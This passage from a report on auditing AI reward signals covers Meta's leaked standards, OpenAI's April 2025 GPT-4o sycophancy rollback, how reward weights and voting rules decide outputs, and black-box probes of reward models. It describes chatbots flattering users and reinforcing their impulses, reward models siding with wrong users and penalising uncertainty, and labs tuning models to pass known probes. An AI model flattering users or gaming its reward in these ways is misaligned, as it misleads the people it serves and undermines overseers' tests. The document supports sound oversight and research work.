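The employees were objecting to the product, so their messages don't show that anyone had noticed the passages in the standards. But a reviewer who interviewed the safety staff in early 2024 could have heard about the risk about 19 months before Reuters published its report. The interviews would also have been a check on the official approvals. Lawyers, engineers and an ethicist had all signed off on the standards, so a reviewer who accepted their approval as evidence of safety would have missed the problem.

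If a reviewer had found the contradiction, Meta could have corrected the standards or left both the standards and its stated policy unchanged. The review would have had an effect only if the reviewer could require an answer or tell someone outside the company.

### Published principles and unpublished rubrics

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called documents like Meta's "some of the best documentation out there" of how AI systems can be expected to behave. He understood why Meta kept its standards confidential but wanted AI labs to be more open about these decisions.

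Labs have become more open about their general principles. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. OpenAI says the public version may omit details but is fully consistent with how it intends its models to behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, a long account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on Claude's behavior, so all other training and instructions should be consistent with it. It also says Claude uses the constitution to rank possible answers, and these rankings can become training data.

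Both companies claim that their unpublished instructions agree with their published principles. Outsiders can't check this because the rubrics and grader prompts that turn the principles into scores remain mostly private. The principles alone don't determine the scores. For example, a rubric based on being honest but tactful could deduct either a tenth or half of the points from an answer that softens bad news.

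Moonshot has released more than most labs. An appendix to its 2025 report on Kimi K2 prints rubrics its grader used in training. Under these rubrics, an answer must not open by complimenting the user or the question, or explain why it is a good answer. The rubrics also discourage hedging, and Moonshot acknowledges that the grader may therefore favor confident answers to ambiguous questions. InstructGPT, whose labelers had been told to reward humility, hedged too much. Because Moonshot published its rubrics, outsiders know to test for overconfidence.

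OpenAI has also released detailed rubrics for HealthBench, its 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, with more than 48,000 criteria written by physicians. As with InstructGPT, outsiders can read how OpenAI evaluates a model's answers but not how it rewards them during training. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a rubric was used in training, testing or both.

### A three-way consistency check

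A reviewer can trace a published principle to the reward model's scores by comparing the published principles with the instructions, the instructions with a sample of labels, and the labels with the scores. The reviewer would also need old versions of the instructions and any rulings on difficult cases. Chinese regulations, covered in a later section, already require AI providers to write clear rules for labelers, so some labs should have such rules ready.

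Suppose a lab publishes a principle that its chatbot should correct users' factual errors. The reviewer draws 200 labeled pairs of answers that the lab kept out of the reward model's training, so that the model cannot score them from memory. In each pair, one answer corrects a user's false claim and the other goes along with it. The labelers' instructions make an exception for minor mistakes, where labelers should prefer the friendlier answer. Two people on the review team apply these instructions to the pairs without seeing the original labels, and settle any disagreements.

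| Standard | Pairs in which the correction wins |
|---|---|
| Published principle | 200 |
| Instructions, as the review team applied them | 150 |
| Labels | 131 |
| Reward model scores | 80 |

The drop from 200 to 150 comes from the exception for minor mistakes. Labelers who follow it are doing their job, so the lab should either remove the exception or publish it.

Carelessness could explain the drop from 150 to 131. If every labeler independently picked the wrong answer one time in six, two labelers would agree 72% of the time, close to the 73% that OpenAI measured. At that error rate, the correction would win five sixths of the 150 pairs it should win and one sixth of the other 50, or about 133. So the labels are not evidence that labelers shared a bias against corrections.

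Random errors cannot explain the reward model's result, because they would pull the count toward 100, an even split, and this count is well below that. A model that chose at random would favor the correction in 80 or fewer of the 200 pairs only about three times in a thousand. The reward model seems to have learned to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user, although most of the labels favored corrections. It might have learned this from a related feature such as length, or inherited it from its base model. The reviewer would need probes to find out.

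The reviewer should also compare the labels and the scores pair by pair, because both totals could be 131 even if the labels and the scores favor the correction in different pairs.

If the lab uses a grader, the grader's prompt and rubric take the place of the labelers' instructions. If there are no human labels, the review team can score a sample by hand with the same rubric and compare its scores with the grader's. For either kind of reward signal, the check requires documents, a sample of data and black-box access to the scores, but not the weights.

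The check works only if the published principles are specific enough for an instruction to contradict them. Almost any instruction is compatible with a promise to be helpful. The check also cannot show whether a principle is good. If Meta had openly adopted a policy of allowing romantic conversations with children, its standards, labels and scores could all have agreed with that policy.

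## How judgments are combined into one reward: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A lab can have sound labels and graders and still produce a bad reward if it combines them badly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later attributed the problem partly to how it had combined its reward signals.

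### The update and the rollback

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted a week after the launch. OpenAI trains ChatGPT with many reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its Model Spec and popular with users. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but does not say what that signal was. The updated model praised users and agreed with them too readily, and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

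Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results than to the testers' concerns and launched the update.

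The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B results were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same feedback it had just added to training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will probably earn more of them whether or not its answers have improved.

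*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users in the A/B tests preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its own account, OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the channel was not part of the formal tests, and a reviewer would need the launch records to find out. The rollback only partly fixed the problem, because it restored the March version, one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described as too sycophantic.

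OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave its signals or an experiment that isolated the effect of each change. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. These explanations agree, but they all come from inside OpenAI. Even in its longer account, the company says only that each change "may have played a part".

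### How weights decide the winner

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and a lab scores two possible answers with two signals. The primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. The user-feedback signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If user feedback carries a share $w$ of the weight and the primary signal carries the rest, the totals are

$$R_{\text{candid}} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w = 0.8 - 0.4w$$

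$$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.5(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w$$

The totals are equal at $w = 0.375$, so the flattering answer scores higher when user feedback has more than 37.5% of the weight. At 30%, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.62. At 50%, the candid answer scores 0.60 and the flattering one 0.70. A reviewer who tested the two signals separately would get the same results at either weight.

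The scale of each signal matters as much as its weight. If the lab rescaled the user-feedback scores, doubling the gap between the two answers from 0.5 to 1, the flattering answer would win at any weight above 23%. A lab could therefore truthfully report a modest weight for a signal that dominates the reward.

Meta has published the kind of experiment that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to an answer with a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on this signal. Helpfulness and safety kept weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so adding the heart signal at 0.3 cut helpfulness from 70% of the total weight to 54%. The team compared the three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for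 each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model had learned to favor goodbyes. At the highest weight, the chatbot repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Its tone also became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the smaller gain could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

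Han and colleagues did not measure flattery, so their results can't confirm OpenAI's explanation. But they changed only the weight on user feedback and held the others fixed, so their results are good evidence that this weight can change a chatbot's manner. Each reward model in Meta's training scored its own set of prompts, so a reviewer would need to see those sets as well as the three weights.

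User ratings may favor agreement more than labelers' judgments do. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, the models scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

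Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people tend to favor answers that match their own beliefs. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings are collected this way. The team did not test this, but a lab could by asking independent labelers to judge a sample of the answers users rated. A reviewer should ask for that comparison whenever user feedback is part of the reward.

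### Whether a test of ChatGPT would have been enough

A sycophancy test on the finished model would also have caught this failure, without access to the reward signals. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI knew what to look for. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI's testers had noticed a problem just by talking to the model. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch. If a regulator could have imposed only one requirement on OpenAI in early 2025, a sycophancy test would have been a better choice than access to the reward model.

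The test would not have told OpenAI what to fix, though. Several parts of the training had changed at once, and a bad result would have been equally consistent with a fault in the user signal, the memory feature or the new data. A lab that doesn't know the cause may suppress the symptom with an instruction in the system prompt and leave the reward as it was, so that the next round of training strengthens the habit again. A test also has to exist before it can catch anything, and nobody would have written one for the goblins that a later section describes. (The general dispute over testing only the finished model also has its own section.)

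Some effects of combining judgments would not look like faults in any test. When people disagree about which of two answers is better, the lab's procedure determines whose preference prevails, but the chatbot's answer may still seem reasonable to any reader.

### When people disagree

Standard reward modeling assumes that every answer has one true score and that labelers disagree only because they sometimes misjudge it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when labelers disagree because of "hidden context", which means factors missing from the reward model's input, such as the labelers' values, income or instructions. The paper proves that a reward model trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss then ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative,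 averaged over all the alternatives.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each row of the table gives the share of people who prefer that row's answer to each of the others.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to both B and C, but B gets the highest score if labelers compare all pairs equally often. Everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's score, and no single set of scores can match people's preferences on all three pairs. The fitted reward model would predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A. A reviewer could detect this error only if enough people had judged the same pair.

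B could be the right choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Borda count tends to favor answers that most people find acceptable, which its critics say rewards blandness. It also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a federal aid program for low-income students. The reward model learns to score that information lower, which helps the majority slightly but could keep a poorer applicant from going to college. Pairwise choices alone can't show this difference in stakes, because labelers with strong and slight preferences may click the same button.

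### Labels made under two instructions

Hidden context also arises when a lab gives labelers different instructions and merges the results. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which labelers had judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both. They then used the models to score pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. In each pair, one answer was safe and the other complied with the jailbreak.

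| Labels used in training | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with labelers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases, nearly seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. But the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so dropping the helpfulness labels would not have solved the problem.

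The last row comes from the team's proposed remedy, a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one. The range is wide where labelers seem to have applied conflicting standards. Cautious scoring uses the bottom 1% of each answer's range, which penalizes answers that are very good by one standard and very bad by the other. When the team used the average score instead, the same model did worse than the ordinary one, at 32.1%, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring. The team did not train a chatbot with any of these models, so the effect on a finished product is unknown.

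The method estimates how much of the variation in scores depends on the answers themselves. A reviewer could use it to look for hidden context that a lab failed to record. One version gave 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two together. Another gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same data, so a reviewer should compare datasets using one version and not rely on a fixed passing mark.

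### Small choices that change the winner

The Borda result assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what happens under other conditions. If a lab draws some answers more often than others, the reward model ranks answers by how well they do against that particular mix. In the example above, let $c$ be C's share of the answers drawn. B's lead over A is then

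$$0.4c - 0.1(1-c)$$

which is positive only if $c$ is above 0.2. If C makes up less than a fifth of the answers, A wins, although nobody has changed their mind. The share can be an accident of how the answers were generated. A language model may write ten paraphrases of C and one version of A, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such near-duplicates can change the scores of the other answers.

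Labs can also change the winner when they clean their data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers replace the individual judgments on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, and A wins the example. This step overrides the 40% who rank A last, though an engineer might see it as removing noise. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that the voting rule also depends on the loss function, so a lab could choose its rule deliberately instead of getting Borda count by default from the standard loss.

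Borda count also gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. If the 60% who favor A pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and A would win. Paid labelers have little reason to do this, but organized users rating a public chatbot might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a partial defense by Kleine Buening and colleagues that uses the median of several fitted models.

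Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how badly each method can serve people on average. They give each person a satisfaction level between 0 and 1 for every answer and compare the average a method achieves with the best average possible. The ratio of the best to the achieved is called distortion, and 1 would be perfect. Some loss is unavoidable when each person makes only one comparison, because choices carry limited information about how much people care. The lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is about

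$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

where $\eta$ measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. At $\eta = 5$, someone who is fully satisfied by one answer and not at all by the other picks the first 99.3% of the time. The formula then gives 2.5, so the best guarantee is about 39% of the ideal average.

One method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this guarantee. It trains the policy to write answers that people would prefer to those of any other policy, without combining their judgments into a single score. In the three-answer example, it would choose A. Standard RLHF can do far worse, and for some ways of choosing which answers to compare, its distortion has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues built these cases to be as bad as possible and do not estimate how close real training comes to them. But some of the worst cases occur when the answers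 people compared are very different from those the starting model usually writes, which a reviewer with both sets of answers can check.

### What to ask the lab for

To judge how a lab combined its judgments, a reviewer would need six things.

- Every reward signal, with the prompts it scored and the typical spread of its scores. This includes fixed rules, such as Moonshot's length limit, that a lab may not think of as reward signals.
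- The weights at each stage of training, and those used for the previous release. A lab can change the weights partway through, so the final values may describe only the last stage.
- The method for choosing pairs, including how often each kind of answer appeared and whether the lab removed near-duplicates.
- The treatment of disagreement, including the individual judgments from before any majority vote.
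- Training runs with one signal removed. OpenAI's changes had each looked good individually, so testing them one at a time had not revealed the problem. Taking one change out of the finished combination is a different experiment, and it can show effects that appear only when the changes act together.
- The record of the launch decision, with the A/B results, the testers' comments, and the names and reasons of the people who decided. In OpenAI's case, the request should cover the Slack channel as well as the formal test reports.

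The training runs would require the most computing power. Each round of Han and colleagues' training took 256 high-end chips one to two days, and a frontier lab's would take far more. A reviewer could start with a check that needs less computing power, by taking answers saved from training and recomputing their total rewards without the signal in question. If the flattering answers drop from first place to second, the signal was responsible for their lead. This check can't show how the policy's answers would have changed over a full run, so if removing a signal changes many of the winners, the lab should repeat the training without it, on a smaller model if necessary.

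## Testing a reward model through its scores: ten open models examined

Researchers have tested open reward models mainly through their scores, and the results suggest how much a regulator could learn about a closed model from black-box access alone.

### Scoring every word

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced exhaustive token search, which uses a reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. The researchers used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", sorted the tokens by score, and read the top and bottom of the list. Each question requires about 128,000 scores for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.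 Because every token is scored, the researchers' guesses about what to test can't bias the list.

The team searched ten reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench. Two came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model ranked "LOVE" highest, and the Llama model ranked "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest-ranked entries were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's were mostly fragments of code.

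Both models also gave very low scores to ordinary words for groups of people, such as "blacks" and "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that the models learned to penalize these words everywhere because the words appear mostly in harmful or rejected answers in the training data. The team compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website whose visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. "Black people" ranked about 200th of some 7,500 items among the visitors and about 6,600th on average among the models. The visitors are not a representative sample, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

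The ten models also disagreed with one another. On the EloEverything items, two models ordered a pair of items the same way a little over three quarters of the time on average, compared with half by chance. A reviewer who finds no problems in one reward model therefore can't assume that another has none, even if both rank highly on the same benchmark.

Some answers, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing ever. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the team accounted for how positive each word was, this effect remained in eight of the ten models for the "worst" question but in only two for the "best" question. Reviewers should ask each question in both forms.

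The method's main weakness is that it tests one-word answers, which chatbots rarely give. A full search of longer answers is impossible, so Christian and colleagues used gradients to look for high-scoring ones. This requires access to the model's weights. For the same question, the Gemma model's best single token scored 4.6 and its worst −9.6. The gradient search found a three-token answer, "LIFE." with two asterisks in front, that scored 9.4. The exhaustive search of single tokens missed this answer because it never combined a word with formatting.

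### Values from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same ten models to test whether the split between "love" and "freedom" was part of a pattern. Four of the models were built on Gemma and six on Llama. The team wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, with small changes in wording such as "in a single word" or "of all time".

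The team used two word lists that psychologists had compiled and tested, instead of reading the rankings by eye. The "Big Two" list separates words about agency, meaning individual goals and achievement ("success", "freedom"), from words about communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family"). The Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. For each model and question, the team took the median rank of the words in each category.

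For questions about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For questions about the worst thing, both differences reversed, as they would if the models scored agency and communion differently rather than just favoring certain words regardless of the question. The effect sizes, measured as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (Cohen's *d*), were between 0.40 and 0.43. Psychologists call 0.4 a small to medium effect. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a rank drawn at random from the group that ranked the words higher would be above one from the other group about 61% of the time.

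The difference is larger among the highest-scoring tokens, which matter more because training pushes the policy toward high scores. On average, the top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama model.

The results from the moral dictionary were less clear. On the positive questions, Llama models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models ranked the words higher in both cases, so those differences may not reflect values.

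The ten models came from five developers and differed in size and training data, so this comparison could not prove that the base model was the cause. The team therefore tested the base models directly, comparing how likely a small Llama and a small Gemma were to answer with each of 82 nouns from the Big Two list. They found the same split, even in the versions that had received no instruction training.

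They also trained their own pairs of reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings within each pair. One pair was trained on the cleaned Skywork data, about 77,000 comparisons. The gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Other pairs were trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. The gap shrank as the data grew, and the team concluded that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

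That figure is not a safe threshold. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, favored communion even more than Gemma did, and 100,000 comparisons did not close its gap with either of the others. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That developer's training method preserves the base model's ability to write text and may also preserve its biases. The team tested only two values in these experiments, on models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, and trained no chatbots, so the effect on a chatbot's answers is untested.

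The training experiments are a strong reason to name the base model in the provenance file, since nothing else in the file would explain why two reward models trained on the same preferences rank values differently. The file should give the exact version, because *RewardBench 2* found different strengths in reward models built on two differently trained versions of the same Llama model. Closed labs often don't release the base model. In that case, a reviewer would need access to the model's output probabilities to repeat the test with the 82 nouns.

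### Changing one thing at a time

Matched pairs are closer to real use. The reviewer writes two full answers that differ in one feature, such as length, and compares their scores. Changing only one feature is harder than it sounds. For example, a language model asked to add jargon to an answer will probably change other things as well.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, dealt with this by rewriting each answer twice. A language model added a feature to the answer and then removed it, and the team compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting were likely to appear in both. They made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each pair. The team then tested four reward models trained on Skywork's data and three commercial language models acting as judges.

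The human judgments were essential because the scores alone would have made the preference for lists look like the worst bias. The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually preferred it too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time.

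Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these preferences to the training data. They sampled 2,500 training pairs and found that where only one answer had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. They describe the labels as human choices, although another reward model, ArmoRM, had picked most of Skywork's winners.

A sample of 100 pairs is small enough that the 60% preference measured for longer answers could be off by about ten percentage points either way. Testing 1,000 pairs would reduce that margin to about three points.

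In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used questions with known answers, so they needed no human judges. To test for flattery, they found the questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score. They then added the user's suggestion to each question and checked whether the correct answer still scored highest.

| Reward model | Sided with a user who was wrong | Sided with a user who was right |
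|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 43% | 84% |
| Allen Institute for AI (Llama, 8B) | 58% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 63% | 60% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The Allen Institute's model almost always agrees when the user is right, but it also agrees more than half the time when the user is wrong. OpenAssistant's older model agrees about equally often whether the user is right or wrong.

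The same team found that all five models penalized expressions of uncertainty. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They also scored confident wrong answers higher than hesitant wrong ones. Training on such scores would give a policy little incentive to express uncertainty.

Dialect is harder to test. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) translated benchmark answers into African American English and found that reward models picked the better answer four percentage points less often on average. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten reward models and found no consistent preference. Scores slightly favored standard English on algorithm problems and African American English on logic and planning problems. When Elle scored single tokens instead, those found only in the dialect texts scored higher than those found only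 in the standard ones. A reviewer who relied on one-word answers would have concluded that the models favored African American English.

Elle's full-text test, however, put the dialect in the question and kept the answer the same. Training on comparisons determines only the score differences between answers to the same question, so a score gap between two questions may have no effect on the policy. A reviewer should put the dialect in the answers, or check whether the model still prefers a right answer to a wrong one when the question is in dialect.

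The size of a score gap also has to be judged against the model's own scale. In the 2025 token search by Christian and colleagues, the variance of the scores was below 0.001 for one model and about 12 for another, so a gap of 0.2 would be very large for the first and trivial for the second. Dividing the gap by the usual spread of a model's scores among answers to one prompt makes results comparable across models.

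### When the lab knows the test

A lab that knows which probes a reviewer will use can train its reward model to pass them, even without any dishonesty. Developers have known for years that reward models favor long answers, and several now choose their training data to prevent it. Fein and colleagues tested the result on school math problems, using a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong answer about as long as the short one. Several of the newer models had overcorrected, choosing the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long than when it was short. These models would have done well on a probe that only tested whether they preferred longer answers.

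Fixing one bias can also worsen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit only a reward model's bias toward length, or only its bias toward flattery, got worse in both respects. After a lab fixes a bias, a reviewer should rerun all the probes.

Reviewers can keep some probes secret and can also look for biases that nobody has listed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts with pairs of answers that a reward model has already scored. A language model proposes reasons for each preference, and the program tests each reason by editing the answers and checking whether the scores change as expected. From just 50 pairs, it found six possible biases in one open reward model, including a preference for prestigious-sounding language and one for uncertainty expressed in numbers, which few reviewers would have thought to test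 for.

### What a benchmark score predicts

Benchmarks are the most common test of a reward model and the easiest to misread. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so they are less likely to overlap with training data, a problem that affected the original RewardBench.

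The benchmark's makers tested whether its scores predict anything useful. First they had a chatbot write 16 answers to each question and had each of 113 reward models choose the best. The quality of the chosen answers correlated strongly with the benchmark score, at 0.87. They then trained a chatbot with each of 17 reward models. Those with very low benchmark scores produced poor chatbots, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced equally good ones. Some of the top scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the chatbot being trained.

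Other studies found that test scores were poorer predictors of results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three tests of how well reward models adapt to individual users. Scores on the best test had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with results after training.

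Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain mathematically why accuracy is a poor guide. In the simplest version of their analysis, training changes the policy's preference for an answer $y$ at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - \bar r\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes the answer, $r(y)$ is its score and $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. Suppose the reward model overrates two bad answers. One scores 0.1 above average and the policy writes it 20% of the time, so it gets a push of 0.02. The other scores a full point above average, but the policy writes it once in 10,000 times, so its push is only 0.0001. A benchmark might count both as one error each, though the first has 200 times the effect.

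Some errors help training. If the policy often produces mediocre answers, scoring them too low can keep it from getting stuck producing them. Shang and colleagues designed accuracy measures that account for how much harm each error does. These usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

A high score can also come from shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searched *RewardBench 2* for surface features that separate right answers from wrong ones. In the safety section, an apologetic refusal perfectly predicted the right answer, and in the factual section, headings did much to separate right answers from wrong ones. A reward model that always favored refusals would score very well on safety, and reviewers could not tell from that score that it also penalized helpful answers to harmless questions.

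For a regulator, then, a low benchmark score is a warning and a high one is weak reassurance. It would be more useful to run the probes on answers that the lab's own policy wrote during training, since those are the answers whose scores affect it. (The next section compares the outputs of actual training runs.)

### Graders need different probes

A grader writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the reasoning can be bad even when the verdict is right. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two graders with almost identical scores on *RewardBench 2*, 87.9 and 88.5, and used each to train the same chatbot. The chatbot kept improving with the first grader, but its performance collapsed with the second, although its reward rose steadily in both cases.

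The team then examined the graders' reasons. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a grader correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but the reason it gives is that the answer has bullet points. On *RewardBench 2*, the first grader gave unsound reasons for 20% of its correct verdicts, and the second for 37%. A policy trained with the second grader could learn to add bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

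This is only one pair of graders, and they also differed in size and training. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the graders' reasons matched them. A grader's stated reason may also not be the actual reason for its verdict. Reviewers can test whether formatting affected the verdict by removing the bullet points, asking the grader again, and checking whether the verdict changes.

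Accuracy is a misleading measure of graders too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one chatbot trained with a specially prepared grader reached a reference rating of 803, then fell to 501. That was below the 542 of a chatbot trained for the same length of time with an ordinary grader. A reviewer who tested only the final checkpoint would not have known that the first chatbot had been much better earlier in training.

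Graders also seem to favor flattery more than people do. In the matched pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the commercial language models preferred the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Reading the rubric might not reveal this. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward to the preferences of a Gemma model that judged answers by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The fitted reward still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers could see and correct this because their rubric scored sycophancy separately.

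Exhaustive token search works poorly on graders. If a grader gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, thousands of tokens will tie. Its scores may also vary between runs, so a reviewer should submit each answer several times. If the grader compares answers in pairs, the reviewer should also submit each pair in both orders.

### Which tests need the weights

Most of these tests need only scores.

| Test | Access needed | Approximate size |
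|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive token search | Scores | 128,000 to 256,000 scores per question |
| Psychological word list | Scores | 14,000 scores for 263 words and 54 questions |
| Matched pairs | Scores, and human judgments for matters of taste | 2,000 scores per feature for 1,000 pairs |
| *RewardBench 2* | Scores | About 7,500 scores |
| Search for unlisted biases | Scores, including for edited answers | Started from 50 pairs in *RewardExplainer* |
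| Check of a grader's reasons | The grader's full written output | Depends on the sample |
| Comparison with the base model | The base model's output probabilities | 82 nouns in the 2026 study |
| Search for long, high-scoring answers | Weights and gradients | Many steps per answer |
| Finding and removing a bias inside the model | Weights and internal activations | Hundreds of examples or more |

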